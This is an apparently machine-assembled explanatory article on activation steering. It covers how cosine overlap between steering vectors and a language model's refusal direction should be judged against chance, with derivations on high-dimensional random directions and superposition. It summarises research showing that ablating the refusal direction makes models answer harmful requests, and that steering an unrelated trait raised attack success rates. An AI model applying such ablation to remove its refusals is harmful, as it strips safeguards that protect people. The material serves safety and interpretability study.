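# Chance overlap between steering directions in high-dimensional activation spaces, and what it means for refusal

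## What steering directions are and what their overlap measures

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. Researchers add a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Different vectors have different effects, such as making the model agree with the user more often or making it invent things more often.

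A steering vector points in some direction in an activation space that usually has thousands of dimensions. Researchers often report the cosine of the angle between two steering vectors as a sign of how far two behaviours share a representation. They do this especially for the direction that controls refusal, because a vector for a harmless trait could make a chat model more willing to help with dangerous requests if it also points away from refusal. But two unrelated directions almost never have a cosine of exactly zero, and how large a cosine chance alone produces depends on what "unrelated" means.

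### The residual stream

Most present-day language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, carrying a vector of d numbers for each token from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream, and d is its width. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe it as a shared channel: each component of the model reads from the stream and writes to it by adding its own output. Attention components bring in information from other tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small feed-forward networks, transform what is already there at a single token. So, leaving out a rescaling step,

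stream after layer k = stream after layer k − 1 + attention output + MLP output.

The residual stream at any depth is the token's starting embedding plus everything earlier components have added to it. A steering vector is one more term in that sum.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that the architecture does not single out individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would give the same model with different coordinates. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions rather than in single coordinates. Their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept has a direction, that adding this direction strengthens the concept, and that the component of an activation along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues count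 successful steering as evidence that this holds for some concepts, but they cite a fair number of counterexamples to its holding for all.

### Building a steering vector

The common way to find a direction for a behaviour is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average activation from the other. The result is a difference-in-means direction. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applies the idea to multiple-choice questions. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would have it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The experimenters append first one letter and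 then the other, and both times they record the residual stream at the position of the letter. Over a dataset D of questions p, with c₊ the letter that matches the behaviour and c₋ the other one, the vector at a given layer is

v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋) ],

where a is the recorded activation. The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, so whatever the question itself contributes should mostly cancel. To steer, the experimenters add v at every token position after the prompt, with a multiplier m that sets strength and sign:

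h ← h + m v.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of m = +1 and 0.45 with m = −1. Steering had much less effect on the probability of the sycophantic answer, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60 at m = +1, where it should have risen, and to 0.56 at m = −1. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form text worse. The vectors for different behaviours had different lengths, so Panickssery and colleagues rescaled them to make the multipliers comparable across behaviours.

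The uneven results are typical. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the method on 36 datasets and found that a vector steers more reliably when the differences from individual questions point the same way as their average. When the differences scatter, one can still compute their average and its cosine with any other vector, but the average may not represent them well.

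Some steering directions come from a sparse autoencoder rather than from contrasting prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each activation. Researchers use it to break activations into parts they hope to interpret, and they can also steer with a direction from the dictionary.

### The refusal direction

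Chat models are trained to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction behind this behaviour in 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. Doing this at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction gave a set of candidate difference-in-means vectors. They tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the best one as the refusal direction. Removing it should stop refusals, adding it should cause them, and the model should otherwise change as little as possible.

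The addition test used 100 harmless instructions. Adding the vector at the layer it came from made models refuse requests they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

The test by removal used directional ablation. Let r̂ be the refusal direction scaled to length one. The operation is

h ← h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

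The inner product r̂ · h is a number that measures how much of r̂ is in the activation, and the formula subtracts exactly that much of r̂. Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and token so that no later component could reintroduce the direction. Refusal rates on 100 harmful requests then fell, and the models produced unsafe text.

Studies of this kind usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation permanently into the weights, which raised the rate for Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2% on one standard test set. For Llama-2 7B, the rate reached 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it, so the rate depends a good deal on the test conditions. It also depends on the classifier that judges the answers.

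*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses this recipe, but with a different dataset, with prompts sorted by whether the model refused them, and with a different token position for each of two models. "The refusal direction" is therefore not quite the same from one paper to the next. A single model can also have several distinct directions that control refusal, as Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

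### What the cosine measures

The cosine overlap of two directions is their inner product after scaling each to length one:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| |r|).

It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. Its practical meaning comes from what happens when someone steers. Adding m v to an activation changes the component along r̂ by

m (v · r̂) = m |v| cos(v, r̂).

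Suppose a toy residual stream has d = 4 and the refusal direction lies along the first axis, r̂ = (1, 0, 0, 0). This loses no generality, because rotation preserves lengths and cosines. Let the steering vector be v = (1, 7, 5, 5). Its length is √(1 + 49 + 25 + 25) = 10 and its inner product with r̂ is 1, so the cosine is 0.1. Steering with m = 2 adds (2, 14, 10, 10) to the activation, so a component of 3 along the refusal direction becomes 5. The formula gives the same increase, 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2.

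The activation moved 20 units, but its component along the refusal direction changed by only 2. In terms of squared length, that is 4 out of 400, or one per cent. Whether 2 units matter depends on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along r̂. If harmful prompts average 9 and harmless ones average 1, a push of 2 covers a quarter of the gap. A much shorter vector, with length 2 and a cosine of 0.5, would give the same push at the same multiplier. Calculating the push therefore requires the vector's length and the multiplier as well as the cosine, and papers do not always make the length and multiplier easy to find. The formula also holds only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers are nonlinear, so the formula does not describe how they transform the shifted activation.

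### Three things called interference

The literature uses the word "interference" for at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Two directions overlap geometrically when their inner product is non-zero. This is the simplest kind of overlap, and one can check it from the two vectors alone, without running the model on new prompts.

Readout error needs an actual input. Elhage and colleagues used the word in this sense when they described superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. The consequence, as they put it, is that "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the reading along a feature's direction as a sum:

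reading = signal + cross-talk + residual.

The cross-talk term is the sum, over all other features, of each feature's overlap with the readout direction times its current strength. A feature that is absent from the input therefore contributes nothing, however large its overlap. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If one feature is present with strength t and the other two are absent, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly, despite the heavy overlap. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel, the activation is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

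Behavioural interference is an unintended change in one behaviour caused by steering another. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness, a trait with no obvious link to refusing harmful requests, raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. They attribute such effects to overlap with the refusal direction. That may well be right in many cases, but it needs evidence, because the cosine between two directions does not always predict how similar their effects will be. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal in one model, covering unsafe requests as well as ones that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet steering along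 any of them had broadly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts.

### Why a cosine of 0.1 needs a null model

Suppose a paper reports a cosine of 0.1 between the vector for some trait and the refusal direction. To judge whether that is large or small, we need to compare it with the distribution of cosines expected by chance, rather than with the maximum of 1. That distribution comes from a null model, which is a stated account of how the two directions would arise if the behaviours were unrelated.

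The simplest null model is isotropic, meaning that every direction in the space is equally likely. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses it to calibrate cosines in models with widths from 2,560 to 4,096. Under this null, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the model's width. That is between 0.016 and 0.020 for these models, so a cosine of 0.1 is five or six standard deviations from zero and very unlikely to arise by chance.

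Now compare a calculation from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). It concerns attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention component, and it uses a cosine between matrices instead of vectors. For two randomly initialised heads of dimension 128 in a model of width 768, the expected value is

128 / (768 + 128 + 1) ≈ 0.14,

and a simulation gives the same answer. Chance does not centre on zero here at all. A reported similarity of 0.1 between two such heads would be less than two random ones have on average. The objects differ from steering vectors, so the 0.14 does not carry over to them, but the same number that looked overwhelming under one null model is unremarkable under another.

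The isotropic null treats steering directions as independent uniform draws from the whole space, which is convenient but plainly false. Steering directions are differences between averages of real activations, and the procedures that produce them often share ingredients. For instance, most of the 11 refusal directions of Joad and colleagues subtract the average of the same pool of benign prompts, and a shared term like that can make two directions more similar whatever the behaviours are. A cosine that is far too large for the isotropic null therefore shows only that the two directions were not independent uniform draws. It becomes evidence about refusal when it also exceeds the cosines that unrelated behaviours would give in the same model under the same procedure.

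## The overlap of two random directions

The isotropic null follows almost entirely from symmetry. Let r̂ be the refusal direction scaled to length one, and let v̂ be a unit vector drawn uniformly from all directions in d dimensions. The goal is to derive the distribution of the cosine z = v̂ · r̂.

### From symmetry to a distribution

Rotating the space doesn't change the inner product of two vectors or the distribution of v̂, so we can rotate it until r̂ lies along the first axis, r̂ = (1, 0, …, 0). The inner product is then the first coordinate of v̂, a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions.

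Only v̂ has to be random. The distribution of z is the same for any fixed refusal direction, including one computed from real prompts.

The overlap z has mean zero because v̂ and −v̂ are equally likely. Since v̂ has length one, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and since the coordinates all have the same distribution, each square is 1/d on average. The variance of z is therefore exactly 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

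Demski, Ustun and colleagues (2014) got the same variance without making all directions equally likely. In *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections*, they built word representations from random vectors, drawing each coordinate independently between −1 and 1 and rescaling the vector to length one. This method slightly favours directions that point to the corners of a cube, but the variance is the same because the calculation only needs coordinates that are independent, follow the same distribution and are as likely to be positive as negative.

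To get the probability of a particular cosine, we need the whole density, and for that we can cut the sphere into thin bands. By Pythagoras, the unit vectors whose first coordinate is z form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − z²). Its surface has d − 2 dimensions, so its size is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−2)/2). The band between z and z + dz lies at a slant to the axis, so its width along the surface is dz/√(1 − z²). Multiplying the two gives

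f(z) = C (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2) for z between −1 and 1,

where C = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) makes the total probability 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, use this density for every pair in a set of independent random directions.

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and 90% of random pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.1. At d = 4,096 the exponent is 2,046.5, and the probability of a cosine beyond ±0.1 is about one in seven billion, so our intuition, which comes from three dimensions, is a poor guide here.

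For large d the density is very nearly a normal curve. Write z = x/√d, so that x counts standard deviations. For small u, log(1 − u) is close to −u, and so

(1 − x²/d)^((d−3)/2) ≈ exp(−x²/2),

which is the shape of the standard normal density. Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, shows that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. He notes that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman looked for the result in Poincaré's writings, where they did not find it, and eventually located it in a 1914 book by Borel, in connection with the theory of gases. The approximation is good long before the width of any language model. When Cai and colleagues plotted the density of the angle between two random directions, suitably rescaled, it was already very close to normal at five dimensions.

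Sometimes a guaranteed bound is more useful than an approximation. The standard one is

P(|z| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−d t²/2).

Ball (1997) gives a short geometric proof in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*. The directions with z ≥ t form a cap on the sphere. Joining every point of the cap to the centre makes a solid cone, which takes up the same fraction of the ball as the cap does of the sphere. For t up to 1/√2, this cone fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − t²). The smaller ball has (1 − t²)^(d/2) times the volume of the full ball, a fraction of at most exp(−d t²/2). The cap on the opposite side, where z ≤ −t, accounts for the factor of 2.

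At width 4,096 and t = 0.05, the bound is 1.2%, while the actual probability is about 0.14%. Demski and colleagues apply Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance and gives a bound of 9.8%. Both bounds are correct, but someone who mistook the Chebyshev figure for the probability itself would wrongly conclude that a cosine of 0.05 is unremarkable.

### Thresholds for real model widths

Under the normal approximation, the cosine's average absolute value is √(2/(πd)), or about 0.80 standard deviations. Five percent of random cosines fall more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, the usual two-sided threshold for a single comparison.

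| Width d | Standard deviation, 1/√d | Average absolute cosine, √(2/(πd)) | Two-sided 5% threshold, 1.96/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.0221 | 0.0176 | 0.043 |
| 3,584 | 0.0167 | 0.0133 | 0.033 |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 0.031 |
| 5,120 | 0.0140 | 0.0112 | 0.027 |

The thresholds change slowly with width, because making a model four times as wide only halves the spread.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, a model of width 5,120, with 320 isotropic random directions. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.0141, against a predicted 0.0140. Five per cent of them were below −0.022 and five per cent above +0.024, where the normal approximation predicts limits of ±0.023. This agreement is expected because the random directions were isotropic by construction, but it confirms that the steering vector itself need not be random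 for the prediction to hold.

The standard deviation in the table, 1/√d, describes how much the cosine between two vectors would vary if one of them were repeatedly redrawn at random. It isn't a measurement error, since the cosine of two given vectors is exact. The vectors themselves are uncertain because they are computed from a limited number of prompts, and using a wider model doesn't reduce that uncertainty. One can estimate it by splitting the prompts in half and computing the vector from each half. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports both the random baseline and this split-half comparison for three models that generate text and images. The random baseline has a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.018, depending on the model. The two halves of the data gave vectors with a cosine of at least 0.91 for most concepts, but only 0.45 to 0.84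 for the image vectors for emotion and spatial relations in two of the models.

Papers use different thresholds for calling a cosine larger than chance. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses two standard deviations, or 2/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses three. Its search models represent each passage as a vector of 768 numbers, so its threshold is 0.108. At width 4,096, the same cosine would be almost seven standard deviations. Cosines from models of different widths are therefore hard to compare until each is divided by its own standard deviation, 1/√d.

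A two-sided threshold suits a researcher who would report an overlap in either direction. A researcher who predicted before looking that a vector would point away from refusal could use a one-sided threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 0.026 at width 4,096. Choosing the side after seeing the cosine doubles the false-alarm rate.

### Many comparisons

Papers on steering usually report more than one cosine. Suppose a researcher compares the steering vectors for nine behaviours with one refusal direction at width 4,096, using the 5% threshold of 0.031 each time. If all nine vectors are independent random directions, the probability that at least one crosses the threshold is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. With 54 comparisons, such as nine behaviours at six layers, the probability would be 94% if the comparisons were independent.

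The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. This works because the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With nine comparisons, the permitted rate for each is 5%/9 = 0.56%, which puts the threshold at 2.77 standard deviations, or a cosine of about 0.043. With 54 comparisons, the rate is 0.093% and the threshold is 3.31 standard deviations, or a cosine of about 0.052. A reported cosine of 0.05 would therefore exceed the threshold in the smaller study but not in the larger one. For other widths d, the thresholds are 2.77/√d and 3.31/√d.

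The correction does not require the comparisons to be independent, which helps because steering vectors from neighbouring layers are often similar. When comparisons are strongly related, it is stricter than necessary. Holm's method, which Luo and colleagues use for their tests of steering effects, is somewhat less strict. It tests the most extreme result against the full Bonferroni threshold, the next against the threshold for one fewer comparison, and so on until a result fails. For nine cosines at width 4,096, the second threshold is still about 0.043, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters in this setting.

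The number of comparisons also includes those a paper doesn't report. Suppose someone searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 65,536 directions for the one closest to refusal. If the dictionary were random and the width 4,096, the best match would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.07. That is well over four standard deviations from zero, so it would look impressive to a reader who saw only that match.

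Comparing every vector with every other makes the number of pairs grow even faster. Cai and colleagues showed that the largest cosine among n random directions grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of log n, provided that the space has many dimensions. Among 1,000 random directions at width 4,096, there are almost half a million pairs, and the largest cosine is typically only about 0.07. The largest cosine can be much higher in few dimensions. They calculate that it can reach about 0.6 by chance among 50 random directions in 30 dimensions. If someone projects activations onto a few dozen dimensions and then compares directions there, the relevant d is the smaller number, so overlaps this large can arise by chance.

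Researchers usually have to simulate the more realistic null models instead of using a formula, and the number of random draws then limits how small a p-value they can report. With B draws, the smallest is 1/(B + 1), because the observed value counts as one of the possibilities. Luo and colleagues wanted to test a steering vector's behavioural effect against three kinds of random direction at an error rate of 1%, but their first run had only 100 draws of each kind. The smallest possible p-value after correction was 3/101, almost 3%, so no effect could have passed, however strong. They needed at least 299 draws of each kind and used 320. By the same arithmetic, testing 54 cosines at 5% with a simulated null takes at least 1,079 draws.

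### Why significance is cheap

Even after such corrections, a cosine can exceed the threshold and still reflect little overlap. At width 4,096, a cosine of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero, but the component of v̂ along r̂ accounts for only 0.05² = 0.25% of v̂'s squared length, and the two directions are 87 degrees apart. For that component to make up a tenth of the squared length, the cosine would have to be 0.32, which is 20 standard deviations from zero.

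Very small cosines can be statistically significant in high dimensions for the same reason that very weak correlations can be significant in large samples. Cai and colleagues point out that the cosine between two vectors is a Pearson correlation, strictly so once each vector's average has been subtracted. A random cosine in d dimensions has the same distribution as the correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed variables over d + 1 observations. Comparing two directions at width 4,096 is therefore like correlating two variables across about 4,000 people. In an extreme example of the large-sample problem, Huang and colleagues correlated a document's perplexity, a measure of how hard its text is for a language model to predict, with the scores from five search models over about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents. The correlations ranged from −0.033 to −0.021. All were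 statistically significant, but even the strongest accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

Even a cosine of 0.05 can matter if the steering vector moves the activation far enough. To carry an activation across the gap between the harmless and harmful averages, a vector with that cosine would have to move it 20 times the width of the gap, while a vector with a cosine of 0.5 would have to move it only twice the width.

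The isotropic null also gives a baseline for how much steering changes the refusal component. At width 4,096, adding a random vector of length L typically raises or lowers it by about L/64. If refusal occupies a k-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction, the subspace contains, on average, a fraction k/d of a random vector's squared length, where d is the width.

Some overlaps are both statistically significant and large. In Gemma-3 12B, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares four steering vectors for admitting the use of a hint, each built with a different kind of hint. Three of them had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. These cosines are more than 20 standard deviations from zero, so they would remain significant after any plausible correction for multiple comparisons. They are also large, since 24% to 67% of each vector's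 squared length lies along the other vector in the pair. Cosines between about 0.03 and 0.1 need more care, because they are often significant under the isotropic null even though the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

### What the isotropic null assumes

The derivation assumes that the steering vector is independent of the refusal direction, which is false when researchers use some of the same prompts to estimate both.

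It also requires that no direction be more likely than any other, but real activations point in some directions more often than others. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, simulated isotropic vectors and found that the average cosines between activations in typical transformers were far higher than the simulation would make likely. In the speech models they tested, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. This figure does not carry over directly to steering vectors, because a steering vector is made by subtracting one average activation from another, which cancels whatever the two have in common. Huang and colleagues therefore treat their three-standard-deviation line as an idealised reference and add a second test based on their data.

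The last assumption is about how to measure angles. The cosine uses the Euclidean inner product, which counts a unit of movement along every axis equally. Rotating the space preserves the cosine, but stretching it can change it. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling the scale of the first axis turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. If the model responds far more strongly to movement along some directions than along others, Euclidean length and angle may describe its behaviour badly.

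When Luo and colleagues compared the effects of different steering vectors, they scaled each one until it changed the model's predictions on a set of neutral prompts by about the same amount. They did this because two vectors of equal length can disturb the model to very different degrees. Weighting the inner product by the model's sensitivity would also change the cosines, so two directions that look orthogonal in the residual stream might not be orthogonal under the weighted inner product.

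## Overlap when a model packs more features than dimensions

The isotropic null concerns one pair of directions at a time. A language model probably represents far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions have to share the space. This crowding sets a minimum for the average overlap, but the minimum is slightly lower than the overlap of random directions, so crowding alone doesn't make every pair overlap more. Overlaps can be much larger, depending on how often features occur and which ones occur together.

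### Why a network shares dimensions

The standard model of superposition comes from the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on synthetic data in 2022. The input x is a list of n feature values, most of them zero in any one example. The network compresses the list to d numbers, h = Wx, where each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. It then rebuilds the list as

ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

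where b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active often, the network gave orthogonal directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it kept all five and pointed them at the corners of a pentagon.

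Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them with opposite signs, so h = x₁ − x₂, and the decoder outputs the first feature when h is positive and the second when h is negative. Decoding fails only when both features are active, because h is then zero and the decoder misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Reserving the dimension for one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error by a factor of 50, even though the two directions have a cosine of −1.

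### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If we allow cosines up to some small tolerance ε, positive or negative, it can hold far more. To see how many, draw M random directions. The tail bound for random cosines says that a given pair exceeds the tolerance with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs beyond the tolerance is less than

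M² exp(−dε²/2).

If this is no more than 1, at least one possible draw has no such pair. So the space has room for about

M = exp(dε²/4)

directions. At width 4,096, that is roughly 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2. Doubling the tolerance quadruples the exponent.

The formula is conservative. At this width, the probability that a random pair overlaps by more than 0.1 is about one in seven billion, so we should expect one such pair only after drawing about 120,000 random directions. The formula is useless for small tolerances, because at ε = 0.05 it guarantees only 12 directions, while the coordinate axes alone provide 4,096.

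Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, gives a version of this argument and adds that it counts the directions available, which a trained model doesn't have to use. The argument also doesn't show how well a model can read many of them at once.

### The floor under the average overlap

The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps between directions can be, however they are arranged. For n directions of length one in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the inner products form an n × n table called the Gram matrix, G = WᵀW, where the columns of W are the directions. Every direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries add up to n. This sum, the trace, also equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. At most d eigenvalues are non-zero, because the directions lie in a d-dimensional space.

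If d numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to n/d, which gives n²/d. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives

mean squared cosine ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

The largest squared cosine can't be smaller than the mean, so the same lower bound applies to it. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.00023, so no arrangement of the feature directions can have a root-mean-square (RMS) cosine below its square root, 0.0151.

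A set of directions that reaches the lower bound on the average is a tight frame. Its directions cover the space evenly: their squared components add up to the same total along every axis. In an equiangular tight frame, every pair also has the same absolute cosine, so the largest is as small as the bound allows.

The three directions from the earlier cross-talk example, which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, form such a frame because their cosines of −0.5 exactly meet the bound for three directions in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses them to represent red, green and blue. When at most two of the colours are present, each mixture has its own coordinates.

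The pentagon from the toy model is a tight frame but not an equiangular one. Its RMS cosine is 0.61, the lowest possible for five directions in a plane, but some pairs have a cosine of 0.31 and others −0.81. Equiangular tight frames exist only for some combinations of n and d. For real vectors, n cannot exceed d(d + 1)/2, which is about 8.4 million at width 4,096.

Random directions have an RMS cosine of 1/√d, however many there are. At width 4,096 they compare with the best possible packing as follows.

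| Number of directions | Lowest possible RMS cosine | RMS cosine of random directions | Typical largest absolute cosine among random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.0110 | 0.0156 | 0.09 |
| 16,384 | 0.0135 | 0.0156 | 0.09 |
| 65,536 | 0.0151 | 0.0156 | 0.10 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.11 |

With 16 times as many features as dimensions, the best packing lowers the RMS cosine by only 3% compared with random directions. It mainly reduces the largest overlaps. Among 65,536 random directions, the most similar pair typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.10, whereas every pair in an equiangular tight frame of that size would have an absolute cosine of 0.0151. The average absolute cosine would be higher than for random directions, 0.0151 instead of 0.0125, because an equiangular frame has no pairs with cosines close to zero.

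Superposition alone therefore doesn't justify a more lenient threshold for a single cosine. If a trait and refusal were two randomly packed features, the isotropic threshold of 0.031 would still apply. If they belonged to an equiangular tight frame of 65,536 directions, even a cosine of 0.02 would be impossible.

### Overlaps in trained networks

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared trained networks with these limits. Their toy networks followed the design of Elhage and colleagues, but some features were more frequent than others, and in most runs an input had one active feature on average. One set of networks had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. A smaller set, with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, let them vary more settings.

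Weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights towards zero, controlled the amount of superposition. With a negative setting, it instead pulled every feature's vector towards length 1, so no feature dropped out. The features then fell into two groups. Frequent features tended to have vectors longer than 1, and there were up to about d²/2 of these. Their mean squared cosine was close to the Welch floor, and in most runs their absolute cosines varied less than those of random directions, as expected if they were close to an equiangular tight frame. The rarer features were more crowded, with mean squared cosines all above 1/d. Some were close to 1, which means that those features had nearly the same or nearly opposite directions.

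For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language model head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Across models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the mean squared cosine roughly followed 1/d. They describe these data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. In their fit to the models' prediction error, the part that depends on width falls in proportion to 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. The toy model predicts an exponent of 1.

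This is reasonable evidence that token directions in real models overlap about as much as chance would produce, at least on average. It doesn't show that the models pack them well, because the overlap between random directions also follows 1/d. Telling good packing from chance would require looking at the spread of the absolute cosines, as Liu and colleagues did for the toy networks. Token directions at the output also differ in kind from a refusal direction in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection between width and prediction error but consider its mechanism unsettled.

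### Noise from many active features

Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once, because the cross-talk in a reading is a sum over all the other active features. Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and their directions are random. Each of the k − 1 cross-talk terms then has mean zero and variance 1/d, and the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The RMS error is

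√((k − 1)/d),

or about √(k/d). With 50 active features at width 4,096, this is √(49/4,096) = 7/64, or about 0.11. The reading for a feature of strength 1 is then typically off by about 11%, although a typical pair of directions has a cosine of only 0.016.

By the same calculation, a steering vector with a typical chance cosine of 1/64 to refusal has to be seven times as strong as an ordinary feature to shift the refusal reading by 7/64, about as much as the other active features typically shift it together. Real features vary in strength and don't occur independently, so the factor of seven is only a rough guide.

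The errors from different features don't always cancel. If the 49 other features all pushed the reading in the same direction, the error would be 49 × 0.0151 = 0.74, even in an equiangular tight frame. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a layer width proportional to k² log n is enough to prevent such a large error for every possible set of k active features, using one fixed linear readout per feature. They also proved that the required width must grow nearly quadratically with k.

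The construction keeps every pairwise cosine below the permitted error divided by k. With 50 active features and a permitted error of 0.1, each cosine must be below 0.002. Keeping 65,536 random directions within that limit takes about 11 million dimensions, according to the counting formula. A model of ordinary width that used random directions would therefore have to rely on errors usually cancelling, or on nonlinear steps that remove some of them.

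Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the nonlinear case, where features are either on or off and a ReLU decoder only has to identify which are on. With n features in d dimensions, a good packing allows the decoder to succeed on almost all sets of active features when the number active is proportional to d/log n. If the decoder has to succeed on every set, the number is proportional to √(d/log n) for random directions and √d for equiangular tight frames. For 65,536 features at width 4,096, with the unknown constants set to 1, these come to about 370, 19 and 64. The advantage of tight frames over random directions is again in the worst case.

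### Frequency and co-occurrence change the angles

The estimates so far treat all features alike, but in real text some are much more common than others. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), the sum of a feature's squared cosines with all the others is approximately 1/h, where h is the effective number of dimensions the feature occupies. For 65,536 features at width 4,096, the average h is 1/16. A feature with an h of 1/4 would have half the usual RMS cosine, or about 0.008. The paper's analysis of the toy model shows that more frequent features occupy more dimensions and receive less noise, although its numbers are reliable only when frequencies differ mildly.

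Co-occurrence can have a much larger effect on overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that when features tend to be active together, the network makes them orthogonal to each other if there is room. With less room, it places them close together, with a positive cosine, and with even less it merges them into one direction. Features that rarely occur together tend to get negative cosines, since a ReLU can remove the resulting negative readings.

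Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested the effect of co-occurrence on real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and recorded which ones occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the same kind of network to compress and rebuild these lists.

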